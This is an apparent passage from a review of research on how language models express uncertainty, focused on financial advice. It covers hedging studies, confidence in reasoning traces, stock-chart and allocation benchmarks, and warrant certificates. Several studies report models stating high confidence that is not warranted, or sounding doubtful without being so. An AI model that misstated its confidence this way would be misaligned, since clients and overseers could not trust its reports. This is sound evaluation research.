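Yona and colleagues argue that wording should follow the model's own uncertainty, even though the model can be consistently wrong. They start with the drawback of withholding doubtful answers instead, which is that some correct answers are lost. How many are lost depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. In the studies Yona and colleagues reviewed, values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

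Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of questions wrong. To cut its wrong answers to 5% of all questions, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it would still have to withhold about 28% of them, and the share would become negligible only at 0.95 or above. They suggest that this is why developers let models keep answering.

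Yona and colleagues propose that models give doubtful answers but word them as doubtful. If a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers and is well calibrated, the user receives 60 right answers, with a warning on all 100. They would reserve the word "hallucination" for errors stated with confidence and treat a hedged error as a hypothesis for the user to check. Under that definition alone, a model could avoid hallucinations entirely by hedging everything, so they also require each hedge to reflect the model's confidence in that particular answer.

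Yona and colleagues also think a model can, in principle, match its stated confidence to its own uncertainty, whereas they don't think it can eliminate errors. A model with a confidence of 0.6 only has to detect that level and choose a phrase to match, whether or not 0.6 reflects how likely the claim is to be true. Some researchers hope instead to find a signal inside models that separates true claims from false ones, which would let a model withhold false claims while losing far fewer true ones. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a signal exists for every obscure fact.

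The proposal works best where answers are easy to check. If the model says "probably five years" about the client's exit charge, she has a reason to look it up in the fund's documents. If it says "Shares will probably recover before you retire", she has nothing to look up. She can still keep a larger reserve, but that makes sense only if the hedge is a good guide to the odds, and matching the hedge to the model's own uncertainty doesn't guarantee that.

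### Hedges on request

Tao and colleagues tested whether models hedge in the right places. They asked models factual questions under a plain prompt and again under a prompt that told them to hedge when uncertain. The small model trained on human ratings then scored the wording, and the researchers compared the scores with whether the answers were right. These are results for SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts:

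| Model | ECE, plain prompt | ECE, told to hedge | AUROC, plain prompt | AUROC, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.542 | 0.196 | 0.616 | 0.818 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.484 | 0.342 | 0.759 | 0.808 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 0.193 | 0.510 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5 | 0.471 | 0.467 | 0.504 | 0.528 |

Under the plain prompt, GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B expressed nearly the same confidence in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Telling the models to hedge made a large difference for Claude Sonnet 4 and almost none for GPT-5. All four models tested are from 2025, and newer ones may hedge differently.

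Tao and colleagues conclude that models are aware of their uncertainty but need a prompt to express it. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 fit that explanation but don't establish it, because the test compares hedges with correctness, not with the model's own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues warn that a model can learn a shortcut such as hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure name. On a test full of obscure names, that shortcut could raise scores even if the hedges had no link to the model's internal state.

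A second experiment by Tao and colleagues comes closer to testing that link. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, answer each of 200 SimpleQA questions ten times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They then trained it on sentences hedged to a matching degree. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, the AUROC of the model's wording under the plain prompt rose from 0.50 to 0.73, and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.28. Because the hedging was based on the model's own inconsistency, the gain suggests that its original wording had left out useful information. On SimpleQA itself, however, ECE fell only from 0.78 to 0.76, so the training did little where the model was confidently wrong.

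### Doubt in reasoning traces

Researchers call a reasoning model's written working a trace. Readers may take a careful-sounding trace as a sign that the model has weighed its doubts. Gani and colleagues tested this with seven models and five sets of questions: olympiad mathematics, graduate-level science, expert questions from many fields, legal reasoning, and puzzles based on short stories. Most tests used 1,000 questions. The researchers split each trace into steps, had the judge score how decisive each step sounded, and estimated the model's confidence at each step in three ways:

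- The token-based estimate measures how strongly the model favours a few candidates for the next token.
- The hidden-state estimate combines the probabilities of the chosen tokens with the model's internal activations, and carries confidence forward from earlier steps.
- The resampling estimate goes back to the start of a step, lets the model continue ten times from there, and counts how many continuations agree with the original step.

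Resampling is closest to the definition of intrinsic confidence. It holds the earlier steps fixed because two complete traces for the same question may share no steps.

The main results cover QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model trained on the traces of a much larger one. Gani and colleagues used a version of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model shows. Scores averaged between 0.73 and 0.78 with the token-based and hidden-state estimates, and about 0.67 with resampling. A model that used the same moderately confident tone throughout could score just as well, so the correlations between wording and confidence are more informative. Across whole traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with token-based confidence but only 0.10 with the resampling estimate, so how sure a trace sounds reveals very little about whether the model would reason the same way again.

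The three estimates can also disagree about a single text. In one legal example, QwQ-32B wrote a trace with an average decisiveness of 0.57, while its confidence was 0.68 by the token-based estimate, 0.73 by the hidden-state estimate and 0.88 by resampling. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may have no single uncertainty signal to put into words. That is a problem for the argument that faithful uncertainty is achievable in principle, because a model can't match its wording to its confidence unless it has a single level of confidence.

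#### Which way the wording errs

The wording in these traces understated the model's confidence more often than it overstated it. The hidden-state estimate showed understatement in 65% of cases and overstatement in 27%. The token-based estimate showed 54% and 31%, and resampling showed an almost even split of 46% and 45%.

This is evidence against the view that models always sound surer than they are, but the result depends on how the researchers scaled the measures. They divided the token-based measure by 8, a constant chosen from early results, to get a number between 0 and 1. A larger constant would have lowered every confidence figure and so increased the measured overstatement. Traces are also full of self-questioning, which the judge scores as very indecisive, but a client may see only the final answer.

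A model's wording could still be far more confident than its accuracy justified. On the expert questions, DeepSeek-R1-8B was right 6% of the time, while its steps had an average decisiveness of 0.68. The comparison is rough, because a reasoning trace can contain many steps that deserve confidence and still reach a wrong answer.

#### Learning to sound doubtful

Gani and colleagues also compared two ordinary chat models with versions that other researchers had trained on reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1. On the graduate-level science questions, the trained versions sounded much less sure, while their hidden-state confidence rose slightly:

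| Model | Decisiveness | Hidden-state confidence | Adjusted cMFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.821 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training on traces | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.529 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat version | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.884 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after training on traces | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.642 |

The training added hesitation and self-correction without lowering the models' confidence. Since both models learned from another model's traces, they may have just copied its style. The result is weaker evidence about reasoning models trained by rewarding correct answers, but it does show that phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider" are unreliable signs of doubt.

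Instructions didn't help much either. One prompt told the models that they were precisely aware of their own uncertainty and gave them a scale of hedging phrases. DeepSeek-R1-8B's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 63% to 77%, but the match between wording and confidence barely changed across models and question sets. Tao and colleagues found a larger benefit from asking for hedges, but they compared short answers with the facts, whereas Gani and colleagues compared reasoning steps with the model's own confidence.

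Resampling can make a simple mistake look more certain than a careful correct answer, because a short argument has few points at which the model might continue differently. In one of the story puzzles, a character moves a logbook from the passenger cabin to the cockpit, and the model must say where her colleague Charles would look for it. QwQ-32B wrongly chose the cockpit after only three steps, with a resampling confidence of 1.000. DeepSeek-R1-8B took 147 steps to reach the right answer, the passenger cabin, with a confidence of 0.535.

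### What confidence reports track

A model's confidence might also affect what it does, such as whether it answers a client or refers her to a human. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions made from SimpleQA. GPT-4o first had to choose one of four answers and was right 63.7% of the time. The researchers recorded its token-level confidence, adjusted to match accuracy on other questions. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to decline, and told the model it was "better to be safe than sorry".

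GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions and correctly answered 69.1% of the rest. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as question difficulty, subject matter or how easily relevant information could be retrieved. At about 77% confidence, the model was as likely to decline as to answer.

To test whether confidence affects a model's decision to decline a question, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B. They took the average difference in activations between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence cases, then added or subtracted it while the model processed new questions. Without this change, the model declined 28.2% of the questions. The strongest shift towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest shift towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy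 on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% under the low-confidence shift to 53.7% under the high-confidence one.

This is strong evidence that an internal state controls whether the model declines, but weaker evidence that the state is confidence in being right. The researchers chose the high- and low-confidence cases by how strongly the model preferred its best answer to declining, so the activations they added partly reflected its tendency to decline.

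In a separate step, the researchers also showed each of four models its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence in words, on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token-level confidence did. But in all four models they helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for token-level confidence. The two measures were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4.

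Kumaran and colleagues interpret the verbal rating as a partly separate self-evaluation and suggest that it may help models detect their own errors. Another interpretation is that the rating reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer. That fits better with the finding that the rating predicts whether the model will decline to answer more accurately than it predicts whether the answer is correct. It also fits their results from Gemma 3 27B. The model's activations just before it answered accounted for 39% of the variation in its verbal ratings and 58% in its token-level confidence, but they separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.59). If this interpretation is right, an assistant's "almost certain" is stronger evidence that it won't refer a client's question to a human than that its answer is correct.

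A firm might want to set the cut-off itself, for example by instructing an assistant to refer a question whenever its confidence is below 70%. Kumaran and colleagues gave models such instructions, with cut-offs from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the cut-off rose, but it didn't apply the figure literally. With a cut-off of about 46%, it was already as likely to decline as to answer when its token-level confidence was 80%.

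Gemma 3 27B rarely declined to answer under the instructions written for GPT-4o, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best. Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4% of questions when it was free to choose, and they left it out of the analysis. The evidence that confidence determines whether a model declines therefore comes from models and prompts that produced enough refusals to study. A firm that relies on a confidence cut-off would have to test it with its own model and exact instructions.

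## Certainty in advice whose outcome cannot yet be checked

A firm needs outcomes to compare stated certainty with a success rate, but for much financial advice they arrive too late. When an assistant tells a client near retirement that bonds "will protect" her savings, nobody will know for years whether they did. Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *ValueBlindBench*, call this the pre-realization problem: developers and firms must decide whether to use a system before returns can show whether its advice is good. Returns can also mislead, since a long-term investment case can look wrong for two quarters and prove right over five years, and a short-term trade can make money by accident.

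Luck dominates any single case, so a firm needs many cases to check whether an assistant's stated certainty is accurate. Suppose an assistant gives a 70% chance that a recommended portfolio will beat inflation over ten years, but such portfolios succeed only 60% of the time. The firm would need about 170 independent outcomes to detect that difference reliably. A large firm has far more clients than that, but everyone it advised in the same year faced the same market conditions. If inflation was high, most of their portfolios failed for the same reason, so a thousand clients may provide little more information about the assistant's accuracy than one.

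Often there is also no single right answer. One competent adviser might put 40% of a client's savings in shares and another 55%, and both could defend their choice. The advice is hard to judge even afterwards because, as *High-Stakes Personalization* (2026) notes, a good process regularly produces bad outcomes, and nobody can observe how the investor would have fared otherwise. The paper describes profit and loss as precise enough to seem like a usable test but too noisy to be one. Its system grades closed investments by process, so a loss that followed a sound plan scores higher than a profit made on impulse. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) likewise scores a model's reasoning separately from its returns, to avoid giving credit for coincidence.

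Someone still has to judge the reasoning, and Chang and colleagues object that experts don't know the outcome either and may give too much weight to good presentation. Language models are cheaper judges, but they have the same weakness. Chang and colleagues, who work for the company Blossom AI, had three models score 1,000 investment rationales, plus 50 that were correct but no longer than 60 tokens. The short rationales scored 2.81 points lower on a five-point scale. Part of that penalty may be fair, since a very short text can't address everything on a scoring sheet, but the scores therefore depend on coverage as well as sound judgment. The models also agreed poorly on whether a rationale took account of the portfolio's constraints (0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement), although they agreed well overall (0.72).

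*Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses language models to estimate risks that have no observable true value, and tests whether the estimates meet conditions that any reliable estimator must satisfy. For instance, they should be calibrated on similar questions with known answers, and relevant new evidence should move them in the right direction. Estimates that fail can be rejected, but passing doesn't prove them right. The same is true of three recent substitutes for a success rate in decision support, which test the evidence behind a recommendation, its stability, and how far its support extends.

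### Checking claims against a chart

In *E2A-Bench*, Wang, Xu and Wang (2026) checked what models wrote about share-price charts against the charts themselves. They gave 20 vision-language models (models that read images as well as text) the last 30 trading days of prices and trading volumes for 323 companies from the HS300, an index of Chinese shares. They presented each company's data as a table, as a chart and as both, for a total of 969 queries. The model had to write a technical analysis, give its reasons, choose BUY, SELL, HOLD or UNCERTAIN, and state its confidence from 1 to 5.

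For each company, a program computed ten facts from the same data, such as the direction of the price trend and whether trading volume was unusually high. The benchmark uses these facts in four measures:

- *Unsupported-claim rate* (UCR) is the share of a response's checkable claims that the facts don't support. A response with no checkable claims scores 0.
- *Reasoning-action inconsistency* (RCI) is 1 if the reasons point to a rise and the action is SELL, or the reasons point to a fall and the action is BUY. Otherwise it is 0.
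- *Evidence-confidence inconsistency* (ECI) is 1 if the model chooses BUY or SELL with a confidence of 4 or 5 when the chart contains no strong signal. Strong signals are mostly extreme readings, such as a price that has broken out of its 20-day range.
- *Net decision reliability* (NDR) combines the other three with *coverage*, the share of responses that choose BUY or SELL:

NDR = coverage × (1 − UCR) × (1 − RCI) × (1 − ECI)

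The three error rates in this formula are averages over BUY and SELL responses only. ECI comes closest to measuring overstatement, because it compares stated confidence with the strength of the evidence.

In the benchmark's worked example, a model looks at a chart and recommends SELL with high confidence. Its reasons point to a fall, so they match the action and RCI is 0. Two of its four checkable claims are unsupported, so UCR is 0.50. The chart contains no strong signal to justify that confidence, so ECI is 1. NDR is therefore 1 × 0.50 × 1 × 0 = 0. If the model had given the same analysis and recommendation with a confidence of 3, ECI would have been 0 and NDR 0.50.

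#### The model with the fewest unsupported claims

Gemma-4-E2B, a small model from Google, had the lowest unsupported-claim rate over all responses, at 39.9%, but ranked 19th of 20 on the combined score (NDR). It chose BUY or SELL in only 6.4% of cases, so its NDR could not exceed 6.4% even with few errors in those cases. Its actual NDR was 5.1%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B ranked first with an NDR of 32.1% because it chose BUY or SELL in 82.5% of cases, although 55% of its claims in those cases were unsupported.

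In one company's chart for 30 June 2023, for example, the price was rising, had just passed its 20-day high and was near the top of its recent range. Gemma-4-E2B recommended HOLD with a confidence of 3 and made two claims, both correct. Qwen3.5-9B recommended BUY with a confidence of 4 and made four claims. One of them, that trading was heavy, was false because volume was normal. Gemma's response has the lower unsupported-claim rate, but only Qwen's adds to coverage.

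The heavy weight given to coverage is debatable. HOLD can be good advice, and a client may well prefer it to a BUY with a false claim in its rationale. The ranking also depends on multiplying the four components. With a simple average, Gemma-4-E2B would rise from 19th to 6th. Wang, Xu and Wang compared NDR with two annotators' overall judgments of 30 responses and found a correlation of 0.47, but coverage alone reached 0.45, so the annotators may mostly have been rewarding willingness to commit.

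#### High confidence on weak evidence

The results for ECI give the share of each model's BUY and SELL responses that combined high confidence with no strong signal:

| Model | BUY or SELL, % of responses | High confidence on weak evidence, % of those |
|---|---|---|
| FinLLaVA (finance) | 36.9 | 15.1 |
| Amsi-fin-o1 (finance) | 81.3 | 14.2 |
| PyFi-QwenVL-7B (finance) | 49.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 71.9 | 8.8 |
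| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 37.9 | 6.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 61.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.9 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.2 | 5.1 |
| PyFi-QwenVL-3B (finance) | 62.4 | 4.8 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.9 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 52.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 82.5 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 54.0 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.1 | 1.7 |
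| GPT-5.4 mini | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 20.7 | 0.0 |

The three models with the highest rates had all been trained further on financial material. The benchmark includes the original general model for three of the four finance models, and the rate was higher after the further training in every pair, rising from 2.8% to 4.8%, from 5.7% to 12.5% and from 8.8% to 14.2%. On the same charts, the ratio of BUY to SELL recommendations more than quadrupled in all three pairs. The cause is unknown because the training data are not fully public.

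The low rates elsewhere are less reassuring than they look, because ECI can only be 1 when a chart has no strong signal, and most of the ten facts can provide one. The signal doesn't have to support the action. If the price has just fallen out of its range, ECI is still 0 for a confident BUY, even though that strong signal points the other way. Some of the rates are also based on very few responses. Gemma-4-E2B's 4.8% is about three out of 62.

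### Strong signals that predict little

*E2A-Bench* checks whether an explanation describes the chart correctly, and doesn't score returns. A confident BUY passes if the price has broken out of its range, whether or not prices tend to rise after a breakout. The benchmark therefore can't show that the chart supports a forecast.

For short-term price movements, that second step is doubtful. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked twelve models questions such as whether Bitcoin would close higher in 30 days. A model could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. The models answered 6.5% of the time when given only the question, and 54.0% when it came with a professional-looking panel of indicators, much like the facts in *E2A-Bench*.

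In a further comparison, a panel of invented numbers raised the share of questions that models answered about as much as a real one did. Models answered 24.5% of questions with no panel, 37.6% with genuine market data and 36.8% with a wholly invented panel. The probabilities they stated hardly changed as the evidence grew, and were less accurate than a forecast that always gives the base rate. The effect varied across the twelve models, as four never answered when shown a panel and three answered with or without one.

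Aggarwal treats short-term price direction as close to a coin flip, which follows from the theory that market prices already reflect public information. He balanced his test cases so that prices rose in half of them, which sets the base rate at 50% but doesn't by itself prove that indicators have no predictive value. Still, if indicators help only slightly, three strong signals justify a probability a little above 50%, not a confidence of 4 out of 5.

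A fair test of evidence therefore has to check both whether the facts are true and how often such facts have predicted outcomes correctly. The second check is easier for some claims than for others. The retirement client's assistant, for example, can cite a long record of bond prices falling when interest rates rise. Aggarwal's models could often identify the harder claims when he asked them to judge first whether an outcome was knowable. They called it unknowable 90% of the time and then answered only 0.4% of those questions.

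### The same client, asked twice

A recommendation can also rest on weak evidence about the client. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) found that language models set a client's investments mainly by one input, her stated willingness to take risk. People don't always give the same answer when asked about this again. In a US survey that interviewed the same people in 2007 and 2009, 41% switched to a different one of the four possible answers. In a laboratory study, about a third of participants changed their answer by two or more points on a scale from 0 to 10 after six months.

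Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, measured what this does to advice. They built profiles of 800 households from the US survey, with age, education, income, net worth and financial assets. Each of seven models recommended a percentage to hold in shares, once with the person's 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer. Everything else in the profile stayed the same. The table gives the average change in the recommended share, in percentage points:

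| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Same prompt twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The last column shows why this test adds to intrinsic confidence, which is measured by repeating the same question and so can't reveal uncertainty that comes from the information in the prompt. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave almost the same figure when it was given the same prompt again, so it would look very confident by that measure, but its figure moved by 35 points when the client ticked a different box.

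Bakshi and colleagues didn't measure stated certainty, because the models in this audit returned only a number, but their results limit what an honest explanation could claim. If a client's recommended allocation to shares would have been 25 or 35 percentage points different on another day, "this is the right allocation for you" is too strong. Wording such as "if you are as cautious as you say, about 30% in shares" makes clear that the recommendation depends on the client's stated caution.

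#### How far should advice move?

Some change is reasonable, since a client who has become more cautious should get more cautious advice. To estimate how much change is reasonable, Bakshi and colleagues used classical test theory, which treats an answer as a person's true attitude plus random noise. In this theory, an answer's reliability is the share of the variation between people's answers that comes from real differences in attitude. Reliability in this sense does not measure how often advice is right.

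The survey answers had an estimated reliability (ρ) of 0.47, the correlation between the two interviews. Age, wealth and the other facts in the profile explained 21% of the variation in answers (R²). The best estimate of a client's attitude starts from what those facts predict and moves part of the way towards her answer:

estimated attitude = prediction from facts + λ × (answer − prediction from facts)

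λ = (ρ − R²) ÷ (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

If the facts predict an attitude of 2 on the four-level scale and the client answers 3, the best estimate is 2.33. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its advice by about 27 points for each level of the answer. An adviser that matched shares to attitude in the same way, but allowed for noise in the answer, would change its advice by about 9 points per level.

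This comparison will always make a model appear to overreact by a factor of about three (1 ÷ 0.33) if researchers treat its ordinary response to the answer as its response to true attitude. Bakshi and colleagues therefore also told the models that answers to the question were very reliable, and used the response to that version as the baseline. Five models' responses stayed almost the same, so they had apparently not been allowing for noise. Claude Haiku 5.5's original response was 89% as strong as its new one and Claude Sonnet 5.5's was 77%, when both should have been 33% according to the theory. By this corrected benchmark, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as they should have.

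The benchmark depends on five assumptions:

1. The answer is attitude plus noise, and the noise is unrelated to the attitude.
2. The noise is also unrelated to the facts in the profile.
3. The model's advice changes in a straight line with the answer and the facts.
4. The correlation between the two interviews measures the answer's reliability.
5. When told that the answer is very reliable, the model responds as it would to the true attitude.

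The fourth assumption is the most open to doubt, because the 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews and some people really did change their minds. If the true reliability is higher, the models exceed the benchmark by less. At 0.57, the figure from the laboratory study, the models moved 1.8 to 2.4 times as much as the benchmark. At 0.8, which is higher than Bakshi and colleagues have seen for any single question of this kind, six models still moved 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as the benchmark, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 was close to it. These assumptions affect whether the changes in advice count as too large, but not the measured changes themselves.

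#### Steadier advice

A warning about noise didn't fix the problem. When Bakshi and colleagues told the models that about four in ten people later choose a different answer, most models changed their advice less, but they also moved all clients towards a middle allocation. For clients who had refused to take any financial risk, the average recommendation rose from 4% in shares to 22%. That might correct the advice for a client who answered by mistake, but it overrules a client who meant her answer.

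Asking the client worked much better. In a scripted test, her new answer differed from her previous one by one level, and the models initially moved their advice by 33.5 points on average. When the assistant asked about the difference and she said she had picked the wrong statement, the shift in advice fell to 1.9 points. When she said the change was deliberate, the models followed it at least as strongly as before. Real clients may reply less clearly than the script did.

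#### Stable but wrong

An adviser that recommends 50% in shares to everybody would pass this audit perfectly. Bakshi and colleagues therefore also compare the change in advice with how much advice differs between people. They say that they measure consistency rather than correctness.

Their own tests showed a more realistic failure. They gave the models 100 households with every possible answer on the scale from 0 to 10. When the answer was 0, two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, recommended no shares for any household, regardless of age, wealth or time horizon. A 30-year-old who answered 0 twice would get the same advice both times, but it may still be bad advice, because financial suitability rules require advisers to consider how much risk a client can afford as well as how much she wants. As Ross and Lo put it, advice that mirrors a stated preference can be unsuitable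 even when it looks well calibrated.

### Varied versions of one decision

Changing one answer tests a recommendation in one direction only. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, vary the whole decision. They define *epistemic warrant* as the range of situations over which a recommendation has support. If a model recommends a laptop over a tablet for college students, the recommendation might hold for engineering students, a narrower case, but not for high-school students, a related one. They distinguish four levels:

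- *No Warrant*: the recommendation lacks support even in the situation described.
- *Conditional Warrant*: it has support there, but not in every reasonable narrower case.
- *Basic Warrant*: it holds in all reasonable narrower cases, but not in every broader or related one.
- *Strong Warrant*: it holds in all of them.

Nobody can observe warrant directly, so Vardi and Sedoc estimate it from a model's behavior and record the result in a *reliance certificate*. They first ask the model to choose between two options, then run four sets of tests and count how often its preference reverses. The first set repeats the question ten times. The second presents the same decision differently, for example by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse instead of which is better. The third narrows the situation in eight ways, and the fourth broadens it in eight ways.

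A recommendation gets No Warrant if it reverses even once in either of the first two sets. If it passes both but reverses in a narrower case, it gets Conditional Warrant. If it reverses only in a broader or related case, it gets Basic Warrant. Strong Warrant requires no reversals.

Suppose the retirement client's assistant prefers bonds to shares for people two years from retirement. This preference never reverses in the first two sets, but it does in two of the eight narrower cases, such as that of a retiree with a generous pension. The certificate would record those two reversals and assign Conditional Warrant. The client would then know to settle whether she has such a pension before acting, which she could not have learned from a figure such as "80% confident".

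A single reversal is enough for No Warrant, so chance can decide the result. A model that reverses its preference 5% of the time has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten repetitions. The certificate also records the number of tests and reversals so that a reader can tell one reversal from six.

#### Certificates and stated confidence

Vardi and Sedoc tested seven models on 100 everyday and professional choices that had no readily checkable answer. GPT-5.6 Sol got No Warrant on 25 of them and Llama 3.1 8B on 81. They also asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Confidence correlated with warrant, at between 0.22 and 0.64, but a model could be confident with very little warrant for its answer. One question asked whether a musician should prefer to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both stated 100% confidence,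 yet both reversed their preference when the researchers repeated the question and when they rephrased it, which showed that the models had overstated their certainty without anyone needing to know the outcome.

In the opposite case, Claude Haiku 4.5 stated only 45% confidence in its choice between Spanish and Russian as the more useful language to learn, but it never changed that choice.

Vardi and Sedoc asked people the same 100 questions to test whether the certificates were meaningful. People tended to agree more on recommendations with stronger warrant, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of the models and a weak, non-significant one for Llama 3.1 8B. But agreement is only loose evidence of good support. For example, people split roughly 64% to 36% on whether coal or solar power does more environmental damage per unit of energy.

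A second check used 40 questions for which specialists had set or confirmed the right level of warrant in advance. The weakest model's certificates matched that level exactly on 30% of the questions and the strongest model's on 60%, so even the strongest model's certificates were often wrong about individual recommendations.

#### A stubborn model

Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model, one that never changes its answer, would earn Strong Warrant on everything. They suggest testing a model on many different decisions before using it, and rejecting it if it gets nearly the same level every time. This test would catch a model that is stubborn on every subject, but it would miss one that gives sensible answers on most subjects but always recommends shares over bonds.

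Their second check is somewhat reassuring. Specialists had also named the better option for 30 of the 40 questions, and on those questions the models always chose that option when their certificates showed at least Conditional Warrant. But specialists often can't identify the better option when the question is about investment advice.

The price-chart case is harder still. A model might recommend BUY with a confidence of 4 whenever a price is rising and has just broken out of its range. Its claims about the chart are true and its reasons match its action, so it does well on *E2A-Bench*. It gives the same advice however the question is worded, and for banks and mining companies as well as for shares in general, so it is rated Strong Warrant. If breakouts predict almost nothing, its advice is right about half the time, but none of the three methods would reveal this because the model applies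 its mistaken assumption consistently.

Only outcomes can show that such a belief is wrong. A breakout recommendation for the next month can be checked after a month, so the firm can measure a success rate across many different months, much as *Scalable Delphi* proposes testing on similar questions with known answers. Ten-year recommendations take too long to check this way. Until the firm has a record of outcomes, the explanation can honestly state that the price has passed its 20-day high, but not that it will keep rising.

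## Correct actions with overstated reasons

An assistant can recommend the right action and still sound too sure of it, as the retirement client's assistant did when it wrote "will protect". An action is *right* here if it was the best choice on the evidence available at the time, whatever happened afterwards. A right action doesn't by itself justify confident wording, because even the best choice may have only modest odds of succeeding.

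### Four combinations of action and certainty

| Action | Certainty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Warranted | A client has $5,000 in savings at 3% interest and owes $5,000 on a credit card at 20%. The assistant tells her to pay off the card, which will save her about $850 a year at current rates. |
| Right | Overstated | A client holds 80% of his savings in his employer's shares. The assistant tells him to sell most of them and buy a broad fund because the shares "are about to fall". |
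| Wrong | Warranted | A client mentions that she wants to buy a house in eight months. The assistant overlooks this and suggests a two-year fixed-term account for her deposit, which will "probably" suit her. Seven in ten of its "probably" recommendations do suit the client. |
| Wrong | Overstated | A client asks where to keep his emergency fund. The assistant tells him to put it into one airline's shares, which "are certain to recover". |

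The man who holds shares in his employer should sell because his salary and his savings depend on the same company. That would be good advice even if the shares later rose. The assistant has no grounds for its forecast, which adds nothing to the advice. But if he believes the forecast, he may sell everything this week and pay more tax than if he had spread the sales over two years.

The house buyer received worse advice than the man with the shares, but the word "probably" gave her a reason to check the terms of the account. A firm would fix her case by improving the recommendation and his by changing only the wording.

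### What accuracy scores leave out

An accuracy score compares a system's actions with the best choices or with the results. The explanation doesn't enter the calculation, so rewording it can't change the score.

Suppose two assistants advise a client on the same 100 bets. Each bet has a 60% chance of doubling her stake; otherwise she loses it. Both assistants recommend all 100 bets. Every bet is worth taking, so both are 100% accurate when scored against the best choice, and both are right about 60 times when scored against the results. But one assistant gave each bet a 60% chance of winning, and the other gave each a 95% chance. Only comparing these stated chances with the share of bets won distinguishes the assistants. The gap is about zero for the first and about 35 points for the second.

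A system can recommend the best choice every time and still overstate its certainty in every explanation. It is more reassuring if its main prediction comes true every time, because it cannot overstate the chance of something that always happens. However, the reasons it gives for that prediction may still be false.

Some financial benchmarks grade the reasoning separately, as *E2A-Bench* does for claims about charts. *RealFin* (2026), which tests models on financial questions with missing information, found a clear gap between answer accuracy and reasoning accuracy in eight models. Some scored reasonably well on answers alone, but their explanations did not support the answers they chose. When the researchers replaced the correct option with "none of the above", most models still tended to pick one of the remaining incorrect answers.

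The reverse mismatch also occurs. In one case from *RiskReason* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview correctly calculated a borrower's probability of default under current and stressed conditions. It then used the current figure to decide whether the loan needed monitoring, when it should have used the stressed one. In other cases, a model classified the risk correctly but got the size of the exposure wrong. The benchmark presents these cases as illustrations and doesn't estimate how common such errors are.

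### The argument from correct outcomes

One might answer that none of this matters as long as the client does the right thing. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The purpose of decision support is to get people to take the right action.
2. An explanation affects a client only by leading her to follow or reject the recommendation.
3. If the recommended action is right, anything that leads her to follow it is good for her.
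4. Overstated certainty makes her at least as likely to follow it.

Overstated certainty does no harm when the action is right, and may even help. For example, a client who keeps putting off paying her credit card debt might well benefit from a push.

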